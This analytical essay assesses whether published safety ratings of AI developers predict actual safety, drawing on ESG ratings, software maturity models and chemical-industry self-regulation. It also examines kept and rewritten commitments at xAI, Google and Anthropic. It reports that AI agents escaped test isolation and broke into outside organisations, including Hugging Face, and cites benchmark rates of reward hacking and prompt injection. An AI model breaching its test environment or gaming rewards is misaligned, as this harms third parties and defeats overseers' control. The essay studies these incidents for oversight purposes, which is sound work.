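Investors have the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six of the main rating agencies, whose scores had an average correlation of only 0.54. It sorts their indicators into common categories to split the disagreement into three parts. Scope is disagreement about what to include, for example when one agency counts lobbying and another doesn't. Measurement is disagreement about how to judge the same thing, for example when one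 agency assesses labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Weights are disagreement about how much each category should count.

Berg and colleagues found that measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. So even if all six agencies had agreed on what to include and how to weight it, most of the disagreement would have remained. Part of the cause was a rater effect, or halo, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in individual categories.

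Measurement probably matters for the AI ratings as well. The Safety Frameworks domain of the *AI Safety Index* covers the same subject as SaferAI's study, so the two should rank Meta and Google DeepMind similarly there if scope were the whole explanation. But in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. By the summer of 2026 the gap had narrowed, with Google DeepMind at a C and Meta at a C-.

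One possible reason is that a panel of experts might forgive the discretionary phrases for which SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down. The reviewers may also have weighted the indicators differently, and the companies revised their documents at different times. Reviewers who admire Google DeepMind's research may also have read its policy more generously. The institute could check for this bias by giving some reviewers the frameworks with the company names removed, although an expert would recognise a few of them from the vocabulary.

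Six companies have scores from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and the correlation between the scores is about 0.76. This estimate is higher than the ESG average, but with only six companies, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.97. Much of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which score well on both. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5.

Agreement can also be misleading when raters rely on the same kind of evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave xAI 14 out of 100 for 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI a failing grade the following summer. SaferAI, which needs only a published framework to rate a company, gave it 16%, close to the median of 18%. The two harsher ratings depend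 heavily on what a company discloses, and the transparency index measures only disclosure. They are good evidence that xAI tells the public little, but they aren't two independent findings that it manages risk badly.

One response to disagreement among raters would be to make them all use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. They also found that the ratings contained useful information despite the noise, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns.

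They could find this out because they could compare the ratings with stock returns. Credit ratings are even easier to check, since a borrower eventually repays or defaults. In a later summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because there is no single measurable outcome to check them against. Ratings of AI developers have no such outcome either.

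### The software precedent

The best-studied attempt to predict results from an organisation's procedures was made for ordinary software. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense kept paying for software that arrived late and full of faults. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey and his colleagues developed a way to judge contractors. Their method became the Capability Maturity Model, which has five levels, and a company has to meet the requirements of each level before it can claim the next. The right-hand column below is an invented equivalent for an AI developer's safety tests.

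| Level | Software organisation | AI developer testing its models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on talented individuals | Researchers test a model if they have time |
| 2. Repeatable | Each project has a plan, and managers track cost and schedule | Each release has a test plan, and somebody tracks whether the team follows it |
| 3. Defined | The whole organisation uses one documented process, adapted to each project | Every team uses the same documented tests and release rules |
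| 4. Managed | Managers measure the process and the quality of the product | The company estimates how many dangerous abilities its tests miss |
| 5. Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to find causes of defects and improve the process | After each miss, staff change the tests and check that the change helped |

A published safety framework is at best evidence of level 3, because levels 4 and 5 require data on results.

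Several studies linked the levels to defects. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared projects in one division of the company. Adjusted for programming language, level 2 projects had 890 defects per million lines of code, compared with 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5. This sevenfold difference may also reflect differences in the projects' difficulty or staff, which the comparison did not adjust for. A company that has spent years moving up the levels also has more reason to publish a success than a failure.

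Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) dealt with some of these problems in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* by studying 30 products from one large firm and controlling for differences such as size and complexity. Higher maturity was still associated with better quality. Higher maturity took more effort to achieve, but the developers saved more effort than that because they had fewer mistakes to fix.

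Better procedures can prevent serious faults, not only trivial ones. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) studied 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm and found that process improvement made severe defects less likely. It helped most on large or complex systems, and less when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. This last finding is discouraging for AI safety, because a requirement such as "the model must not pose an unacceptable risk" is very ambiguous.

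Bollinger and McGowan had attacked the scheme in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (1991), before most of this evidence existed. They questioned whether the government should use it to decide who got large software contracts, and argued that its grades were too crude for such important decisions. Under the institute's original method, a contractor reached a level by answering "yes" to 80% of that level's yes-or-no questions and to 90% of the ones marked as most important. A contractor near the cut-off could therefore move a whole level on a single answer.

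The defect studies don't fully answer this criticism. They came after the institute had revised the model and its appraisal methods, and they show that higher maturity is associated with higher quality on average, mostly within single firms. They don't show that a level 3 company will deliver a better system than a level 2 competitor on a particular contract.

Much like the maturity levels in 1991, ratings of AI developers are plausible and increasingly influential, but nobody has tested them against results. They will be harder to test than the maturity levels were, because software projects produce thousands of defects, which developers record anyway, and the researchers could compare projects inside one firm. In official evaluations, a trained team also visited the contractor and could ask for the records behind an answer, which no rater of AI developers can do.

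### The incidents of July 2026

In the 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, which Axios covered on 7 July, the panel ranked OpenAI narrowly first for Risk Assessment. The index had a real-world test between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

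Anthropic also announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google and Meta disclosed unauthorised actions by models under test too.

The written comments were a better guide to what happened than the rankings. OpenAI ranked first in the domain with only a C+, down from a B in the winter, and the panel hadn't claimed that this made it the developer least likely to lose control of a test. The domain rewards wide-ranging tests and has no indicator for containing the models being tested. The nearest indicator, monitoring and control of models in internal use, is in the Existential Safety domain, where OpenAI got a D+. The Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal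 use before models went into broad use inside the company, and Stelling and colleagues had warned that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry.

Anthropic's disclosure is a bigger problem for the index. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and at least one of the breaches seems to have happened before then. If so, the panel was missing one of the most important facts about Anthropic's testing at the time, not just failing to predict a later event. Changing the weights would not have helped.

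Taken at face value, the incidents suggest that high scores are a bad sign. The four developers just mentioned have the four highest overall scores of the nine in the index. The index also records an earlier case in which an Alibaba Cloud agent acted without permission, bringing the number of companies with incidents to five. If scores and incidents were unrelated, the four highest scorers would all be among those five companies only about 4% of the time.

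The link between high scores and break-ins doesn't show that good governance causes break-ins, because the developers with high scores also tend to have the strongest models, and they run more tests. A weak model can't break into a well-defended company, however carelessly its developer tests it. The number of tests matters too. Suppose one company runs 1,000 risky evaluations a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident, while another runs 50, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The first company expects one incident a year and the second expects one every two years, although each of the first company's tests is ten times less likely to cause an incident.

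Disclosure biases the count in the same direction. The index gives credit for openness, so a company that reports its own incidents will tend to score well and also to have more known incidents. This effect is strong for incidents that outsiders would never have traced, but weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim made public before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey in 2026, and its lack of reported incidents of this kind is weak evidence that it had none.

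All of these factors make highly rated companies look worse than they are, so the incidents can't show that the ratings are useless, but they can't support the ratings either. If defenders of the ratings attribute every incident at a highly rated company to strong models, thorough testing and honesty, they have to say what kind of incident would count against the score.

### What a fair test would need

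Raters would have to say in advance what each score is supposed to predict. A good grade for testing might predict that outsiders will find few dangerous abilities the company missed. A good grade for internal control might predict fewer unauthorised actions per evaluation. Without such predictions, anyone can pick the domain whose grade fits an incident after it happens, as with OpenAI's D+.

Companies would also have to report incidents, including near misses, to a body they don't control, using a common definition. They would need to report how many evaluations they ran, how many agents were involved, how much access the agents had to tools and the internet, and how capable the models were. An incident count means little without these figures, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training or testing after the incidents, which left fewer chances for another.

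Suppose two developers run the same number of comparable tests, and one has twice the other's rate of incidents. A researcher would need a combined total of about 70 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one rate were ten times the other, about nine would be enough. Break-ins at outside organisations are much too rare to detect a twofold difference, so the researcher would have to count near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails.

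Because there are so few AI developers, comparisons within each company would be more informative than a ranking of companies. Harter and his colleagues could learn from a single firm because it had many products. An AI developer similarly has many models and rounds of tests, so an outside researcher could check whether incidents became rarer after the developer tightened a particular procedure, allowing for the growing abilities of its models.

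Independent tests of released models avoid some of these difficulties, because every model faces the same tasks and no developer can hide the results. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a tracker that covers 17 such benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. OpenAI's best model reward hacked 0.8% of the time, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9% of the time. These results match the *AI Safety Index* fairly well, except that a model from Google DeepMind, which ranks third in the index, reward hacked 62.8% of the time.

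The order changes on another of the tracker's benchmarks, which tests prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two of Google's models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Google's results on the two benchmarks come from different models, and one company's models can evidently behave very differently. A single score for the company can't predict how all of them will behave, and a researcher could make the ratings look good or bad by choosing the benchmark. These tests also provide little evidence about how a developer handles models before release, which is when OpenAI's agents got out.

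## Why scoring documents rewards documentation

Ratings can change the companies they measure. A developer that wants a better score will look for the cheapest way to get one, and if raters mainly read its documents, the cheapest way may be to write more. The argument that ratings push companies towards paperwork has four premises:

1. Raters see mainly what companies publish.
2. A score rises when a company describes a practice, whether or not its staff carry it out.
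3. Companies care about their scores.
4. Describing a practice costs less than carrying it out.

This is an application of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose there are 50 careful developers and 50 careless ones, and nobody rates them. Forty of the careful developers and ten of the careless ones publish a detailed framework, so a developer with a detailed framework has an 80% chance of being careful. Then raters start grading frameworks, and customers start reading the grades. Eight more careful developers and 26 more careless ones publish detailed frameworks. The average score goes up, but a developer with a detailed framework now has only a 57% chance of being careful.

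The example assumes that careless developers stay careless after writing a framework. If writing one makes some of them more careful, the ratings may do some good even as the scores become less informative.

### What raters can see

SaferAI scores only the text of frameworks, so the first premise is true of its ratings by design. It is also true of the White House study, for which Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had chosen to release. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer if companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". This keeps a company from losing points over a rumour, but it also lets the company choose the evidence. Wang and colleagues add that they probably missed some documents, partly because companies take pages down or put them several layers deep in their websites. A company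 could therefore have gained points by making its documents easier to find.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor strategy and implementation. But its panel also considers information the companies would not have chosen to publish, which better drafting could not have changed. In the summer 2026 edition of its index, reviewers faulted OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicides and self-harm, and Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. They also found that whistleblowing policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match what had happened to employees who spoke up.

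The index also uses external benchmarks, and a company can't raise its scores on these by rewriting its policies. But it can train its models to do well on a known benchmark, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Benchmarks make up four of the nine indicators in one of the six domains. If the reviewers weighted those nine equally, benchmarks would account for about 7% of the overall grade.

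But the companies answer the institute's survey themselves, so most of what the panel knows about a developer's internal conduct still comes from the developer.

### Credit for describing a practice

xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Stelling and colleagues mention this as an example of a company failing to follow through. But they take each framework at face value, so the broken promise earned xAI the same marks as a kept one would have.

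Something similar may have happened in the Future of Life Institute's index, where signing safety commitments helped raise Z.ai's grade for safety frameworks. If those commitments included the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, the company gained marks for a promise it still hasn't kept.

Because SaferAI marks down hedged wording, a company that wants a high score has to make promises specific enough that it could be caught breaking them. That puts some pressure on the company, but only if somebody checks. Harrow, the invented developer that skipped four of its ten promised tests, would lose no marks for doing so.

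Companies have a harder time earning points for things they haven't done when a rating scores disclosed practice rather than promises. A company that describes a security programme it doesn't have is lying about the present, whereas one that promises a programme and never builds it can say that the work is late. But even an honest disclosure can raise a score without improving safety. Each of the 30 questions in the White House study was worth 3.3 percentage points. A company that already had a good programme against insider threats could have gained those points by writing a blog post about it, which would have informed the public but made its model weights no safer.

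### Whether developers care about their scores

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They hope ratings will lead AI developers to improve, but accept that some might make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. So far, there is little public evidence that a rating has changed an AI developer's documents or practices.

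Meta is the most suggestive case. Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's ratings of October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Meta could have been responding to a bad grade, but SaferAI had also stopped counting research papers and system cards, which probably hurt Google DeepMind more than Meta. Meta also had another reason to write a framework, because the deadline for the Seoul commitments was in February 2025. Google DeepMind cared enough about the result to tell *TIME* that the report didn't take all of its safety efforts into account.

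New laws have probably also led developers to change their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The risk of a fine from a regulator gives a developer more reason to revise its framework than the risk of a low grade from a review panel.

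SaferAI, one of the raters, advised G42 on writing its safety framework, so its ideas certainly reached that framework. But this advice doesn't show that G42 was trying to raise its score.

Some developers have passed up points they could easily have earned. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, although answering is itself an indicator, and the leading companies weakened their pause pledges despite the criticism this was bound to attract. Most companies also haven't copied one another's best passages, although doing so would have raised their SaferAI scores considerably. Companies hadn't had long to react to the ratings, but this suggests that developers didn't care much about the score, or that making a firm promise in public has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to write.

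Companies would have more reason to care about their grades if the grades affected investment, as ESG ratings do. Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, studied investors who had signed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment. When a company's stated aspirations on sustainability rose by one standard deviation, these investors increased their holdings in it by about 4.5%. They didn't respond to changes in its performance. If customers or investors came to rely on safety grades, AI developers would be similarly tempted to strengthen their written commitments without improving their practice.

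### A code without an inspector

Symbolic compliance is a type of policy–practice decoupling in which a company adopts the outward form of a rule without changing its conduct. Researchers have looked for it where they could measure conduct independently.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own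 progress every year. No outsider had to check their reports, and the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They also tracked whether each company was getting cleaner or dirtier relative to its peers.

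Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't make them improve faster than non-members.

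Adjusted for toxicity, emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the same period. A member could truthfully have told the public that it followed a detailed code and that the industry's pollution was falling, even if the code did not contribute to the fall. An AI developer could similarly mistakenly credit its framework for a decline in misuse of its models that had some other cause.

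The study is a warning about unenforced codes, but it doesn't show that all industry codes fail. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's programme, which another researcher had judged highly successful. That programme was backed by a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended with an order to shut down.

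Formal procedures can also protect a company in court. American employers responded to civil rights law by creating formal structures such as grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that courts came to accept these structures as proof of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. An employer could therefore benefit from having a procedure even if it protected nobody. King and Lenox suggest that, after an accident, a chemical company could use its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. An AI developer might try to use its safety framework in the same way.

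### Promises that came true, or didn't

Research on ESG ratings bears more directly on what raters reward. In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, the first of two versions of their paper discussed here, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) sorted 169 measures into what companies promise and what they achieve. Reports, policies, activities and targets counted as promises, while emissions, injuries and scandals counted as results. For example, a policy on reducing waste was a promise, and the amount of waste a company produced for its size was a result.

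To combine these measures without deciding, say, how many workplace accidents are as bad as a tonne of carbon dioxide, they compared companies in pairs within each industry. One company outranked another only if it was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Its score was the number of companies it outranked minus the number that outranked it, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

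The 2022 version of the paper by Bams and van der Kroft covered 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020. They found that three major ESG ratings mainly reflected promises and were often negatively related to results, and that companies had not fulfilled their promises up to 15 years later. A portfolio of the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry had 40% higher emissions and 217% more controversies than the market as a whole.

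Those results would strongly support the documentation argument, but the researchers have since reversed part of their conclusion. In the 2026 version, which covers 9,130 companies up to 2022, Bams and van der Kroft still found that ratings followed promises closely and results only weakly. This time, though, companies that promised more later improved more. They followed through most on subjects that investors watch closely, such as greenhouse gas emissions. They also carried out green investment plans about three times as fast as they met targets for cutting emissions, which take longer to achieve.

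Both versions find that ESG raters reward promises more than results, but they differ on whether the promises are empty. A detailed policy may be an early step towards better conduct, which would help justify rating it. But the companies in the study had years to fulfil their promises. AI developers release new models every few months, so a safeguard introduced five years after it was promised would come too late for many of those models.

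Another study found a similar pattern, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. ESG scores from the data company LSEG had a correlation of 0.57 with what companies claimed about their environmental efforts and −0.26 with what they did. The gap between claims and performance was smaller at companies followed by more financial analysts. Bams and van der Kroft also used LSEG's data, so the two studies may share some errors.

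None of this research measures how much of a burden it is for an AI developer to write a rule or to follow one. Following it is presumably the greater burden, usually, since a proper test may occupy skilled staff for weeks and delay a launch. But writing a good document also takes work, because nobody can give a convincing account of how an attacker might use a model without working out how the attack would go. That work may improve the safeguards. A firm promise also gives critics and lawyers something to use against the company, which is a reason to write a vaguer one.

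### The case for rating documents

A published rule lets people recognise a breach. xAI's failure to release a model card with Grok 4 was a broken commitment only because the company had promised to share its results. At Harrow, a tester who objects to a skipped test can point to the policy and ask who authorised the exception. A tester at Pell, the invented developer that evaluates its models "as appropriate", can only say that she disagrees with her manager. A journalist or a court would also find it hard to show that Pell had broken a commitment.

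Publishing rules also makes it easier to see when a company weakens them. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4's results on tests of cyber ability exceeded the thresholds that xAI later dropped from its draft framework. Nobody outside xAI could have made that comparison if the draft had been vague or private. Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain such changes, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

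A rule also has to exist before anyone can check whether a developer follows it, and Pell's rule is too vague for anyone to tell whether Pell has broken it. A rater who persuades Pell to write down its tests makes a later audit possible, even if the tests themselves don't change.

These are good reasons to rate how specific and checkable a framework is, but the benefits depend on somebody checking. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law separately required companies to report their emissions. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable public register of the tests AI developers skipped or the dangerous abilities they missed.

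The chemical industry's later response suggests that outside assessment can change what companies do as well as what they write. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry resisted the findings at first, but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification, and set up a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He adds that later research seems to show a positive effect, with members now more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

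King is describing the influence of his own work, although he says a federal government report also credits it. The original paper already reported that the programme was moving towards outside verification, so some of the change might have happened anyway. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied by citing a new management system, a mandatory security programme with outside verification, and praise for Responsible Care at a United Nations summit. The praise was evidence of the programme's reputation, not of lower emissions.

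Even if the study did cause the reforms, it only partly supports rating documents. King and Lenox embarrassed the industry with figures on pollution, and a chemical company couldn't have improved those figures by rewriting its code.

### How far the argument holds

When a rater relies on a developer's documents, the easiest way for the developer to raise its score is usually to write more or better documents. A higher score then shows that the documents have improved, but the rater needs other evidence to tell whether practice has too. There is too little evidence to claim that ratings have already led AI developers to put paperwork before safety, and it isn't even clear that any developer has changed its framework because of a rating.

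This applies most strongly to SaferAI's scores. It applies less to the White House study, where a company had to claim that it was already doing something, and least to the parts of the *AI Safety Index* that draw on benchmarks, court cases and the treatment of whistleblowers. SaferAI could look for broken promises as well as strong ones, but it would need to set the penalties carefully. Suppose a company earns 10 points for a strong promise and loses 20 if it is caught breaking it, but the rater discovers only one breach in five. A company that never intends to keep the promise gains 10 points and loses an average of 4, for a net gain of 6.

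The penalty would have to exceed 50 points for empty promises to lower a company's expected score. But a penalty that large might also deter honest companies from promising anything specific, because they could break a rule by accident. If the rater could discover four breaches in five, a penalty of just over 12.5 points would be enough.

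## Commitments kept, broken and rewritten

A rater who wants to penalise broken promises has to decide what counts as breaking one. Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, but the shortfall he describes is against "emerging global standards". A company can fall well below a standard it never accepted without breaking a commitment.

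### Four states of a commitment

A company has kept a difficult commitment if it did what it promised even though this delayed a launch, lost it money or helped a rival. It has broken a commitment if the condition that triggers the commitment arose and the company didn't do what the wording in force at the time required. It has rewritten a commitment before it applied if it changed the wording before that condition arose. A commitment is impossible to check if the wording is too loose or the evidence too secret for outsiders to tell whether the company is meeting it. Many promises fit none of these descriptions because keeping them takes almost no sacrifice.

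To classify a commitment as kept, broken or rewritten, a rater needs the date its condition arose, the date the company last changed its wording, and a record of what the company did. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer with the strict policy, promises in January that outsiders will spend four weeks testing any model with dangerous biological abilities before its release. On 1 June, a model shows those abilities.

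| What Harrow does | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| Holds the model back for four weeks of testing while a rival launches | Kept at a cost |
| Releases the model after one week of testing | Broken |
| Cuts the promise to one week in May, then tests for one week | Rewritten before it applied |
| Cuts the promise to one week on 10 June, then tests for one week | Broken, because the January wording was in force on 1 June |
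| Promised only to test "as appropriate" | Impossible to check |

The test is easy to apply to Harrow because everyone knows when the model became dangerous. A real developer usually runs the tests itself and decides when a model has crossed a threshold, so it has some control over that date as well as the date it changes its promise. A change in May could also be an evasion if Harrow's staff already knew what the June model would be able to do. A rater should therefore record how much time passed between the change and the condition arising.

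### Missing frameworks and late model cards

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline of February 2025 and anyone can see whether a company has published one. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Mistral or Z.ai on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

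The institute doesn't grade the other four, so the evidence about them is older. There may also be more than six defaulters. Twenty companies signed, and Stelling and colleagues count IBM and Samsung in neither the six nor the twelve that published. A signatory that has stopped building frontier models could reasonably argue that the pledge no longer applies to it. Mistral and Z.ai have broken their commitments and can't easily make this argument, since both still compete, with models strong enough for the institute to include them.

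xAI did eventually publish the model card that was missing when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. xAI could reply to the charge of breaking its framework that the document was still a draft in July. But the draft was also the only framework it had at the Seoul deadline, and it would be odd for xAI to get credit for the draft as a framework while disowning the promises in it.

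xAI dropped its cyber thresholds only in August, after Grok 4 had exceeded them. If the draft counted as a commitment, a rater should judge xAI by the earlier wording.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify as a commitment kept or broken. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a model card in mid-April. It told TechCrunch that the March version was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge (*TIME*, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025).

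The Seoul text commits companies to being open about how they carry out their safety commitments, but it sets no deadline for publishing a model card. The card was early by Google's definition of a release, since general availability came only in June, but about three weeks late by the critics' definition, because people outside the company were already using the model. The critics have the better argument about safety, since labeling a model experimental doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous. But the pledge was too loose to make the delay a clear breach. A promise to publish the card on the first day outsiders can use the model would have settled the dispute.

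### Lapses that Anthropic reported

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four departures from the policy's wording:

- Its latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Testers replaced some of the tasks that the policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy, without updating the policy. Anthropic considered the policy ambiguous on whether it had to.
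- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay but harder to assess for the missing techniques, because a test that doesn't draw out an ability can't measure how much it missed.

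The new version of the policy, published with the review, doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. Anthropic's reasons were sensible, since staff had been testing often to meet the three-month schedule when they could have been improving the tests, and nobody could predict a margin with any confidence. But the lapses still count as breaches because the old wording was in force when they happened. Anthropic also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. If a company relaxes a rule each time it breaks one, it will eventually comply with all its rules, but only because they require very little.

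Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the three days if the company hadn't disclosed them. If raters deduct as much for a lapse a company reports as for one a journalist uncovers, companies have a reason not to look for their own lapses. It would also be a mistake to assume that a company with no reported lapses has had none.

### Changes made shortly before a rule applied

Anthropic made two other changes in the months before it introduced its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. On 31 March 2025, it dropped its original commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

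On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level. The threats it covered had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get it by jailbreaking a public model than by stealing one.

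Anthropic rewrote both promises just before they applied. It was presumably already developing the models that would need the new safeguards when it made the first change, and it made the second in the same month that it activated those safeguards. The argument about insiders may be correct, but it would be more reassuring if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, when nobody had to implement the standard.

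The safeguards are also one of the better examples of a company keeping a commitment that put some burden on its operations. Anthropic's policy required protection against people who wanted help with chemical and biological weapons. To comply, according to Anthropic (2026), the company developed increasingly accurate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It describes the burden as reasonable, so the example doesn't show what it would have done if complying had meant a delay of several months.

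### The pause pledge, before and after

Anthropic made the larger revision in February 2026, when it replaced its pledge to pause training with one that depends on its competitors. Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update so far. The old version contained the sentence "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The table compares the main terms.

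| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs third-level security, and that security isn't ready | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and either clearly leads the field or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained |
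| What it must achieve | Security that meets the standard and is sufficient for the model | If it leads, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; otherwise, safety at least as good as its competitors' |
| When it can resume | When the security is in place | When it achieves this, or, if it was leading, when it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| If a careless rival is close behind | It must still pause, subject to a clause that let it lower the safeguards | It doesn't have to delay |

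Version 3.0 defines a "highly capable" model as one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. A model that only helped a novice make a known biological weapon wouldn't trigger a delay under these terms, although Anthropic still plans to maintain its third-level protections against that danger.

The bottom row of the table shows the most important change, because a developer has the most to lose from pausing when it has a close rival. But the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic's models therefore added little risk. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

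Anthropic had several reasons for the change besides the danger of handing the lead to less careful developers. It had expected clear thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help measure the risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

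The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the higher-level safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

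Anthropic says it restructured the policy before it reached those higher levels, which would make this a commitment rewritten before it applied. That seems the best classification, but it relies on Anthropic's own assessment of its models. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway. If a later threshold had called for a pause, Anthropic would have relied on the same subjective judgement to decide whether it had to stop.

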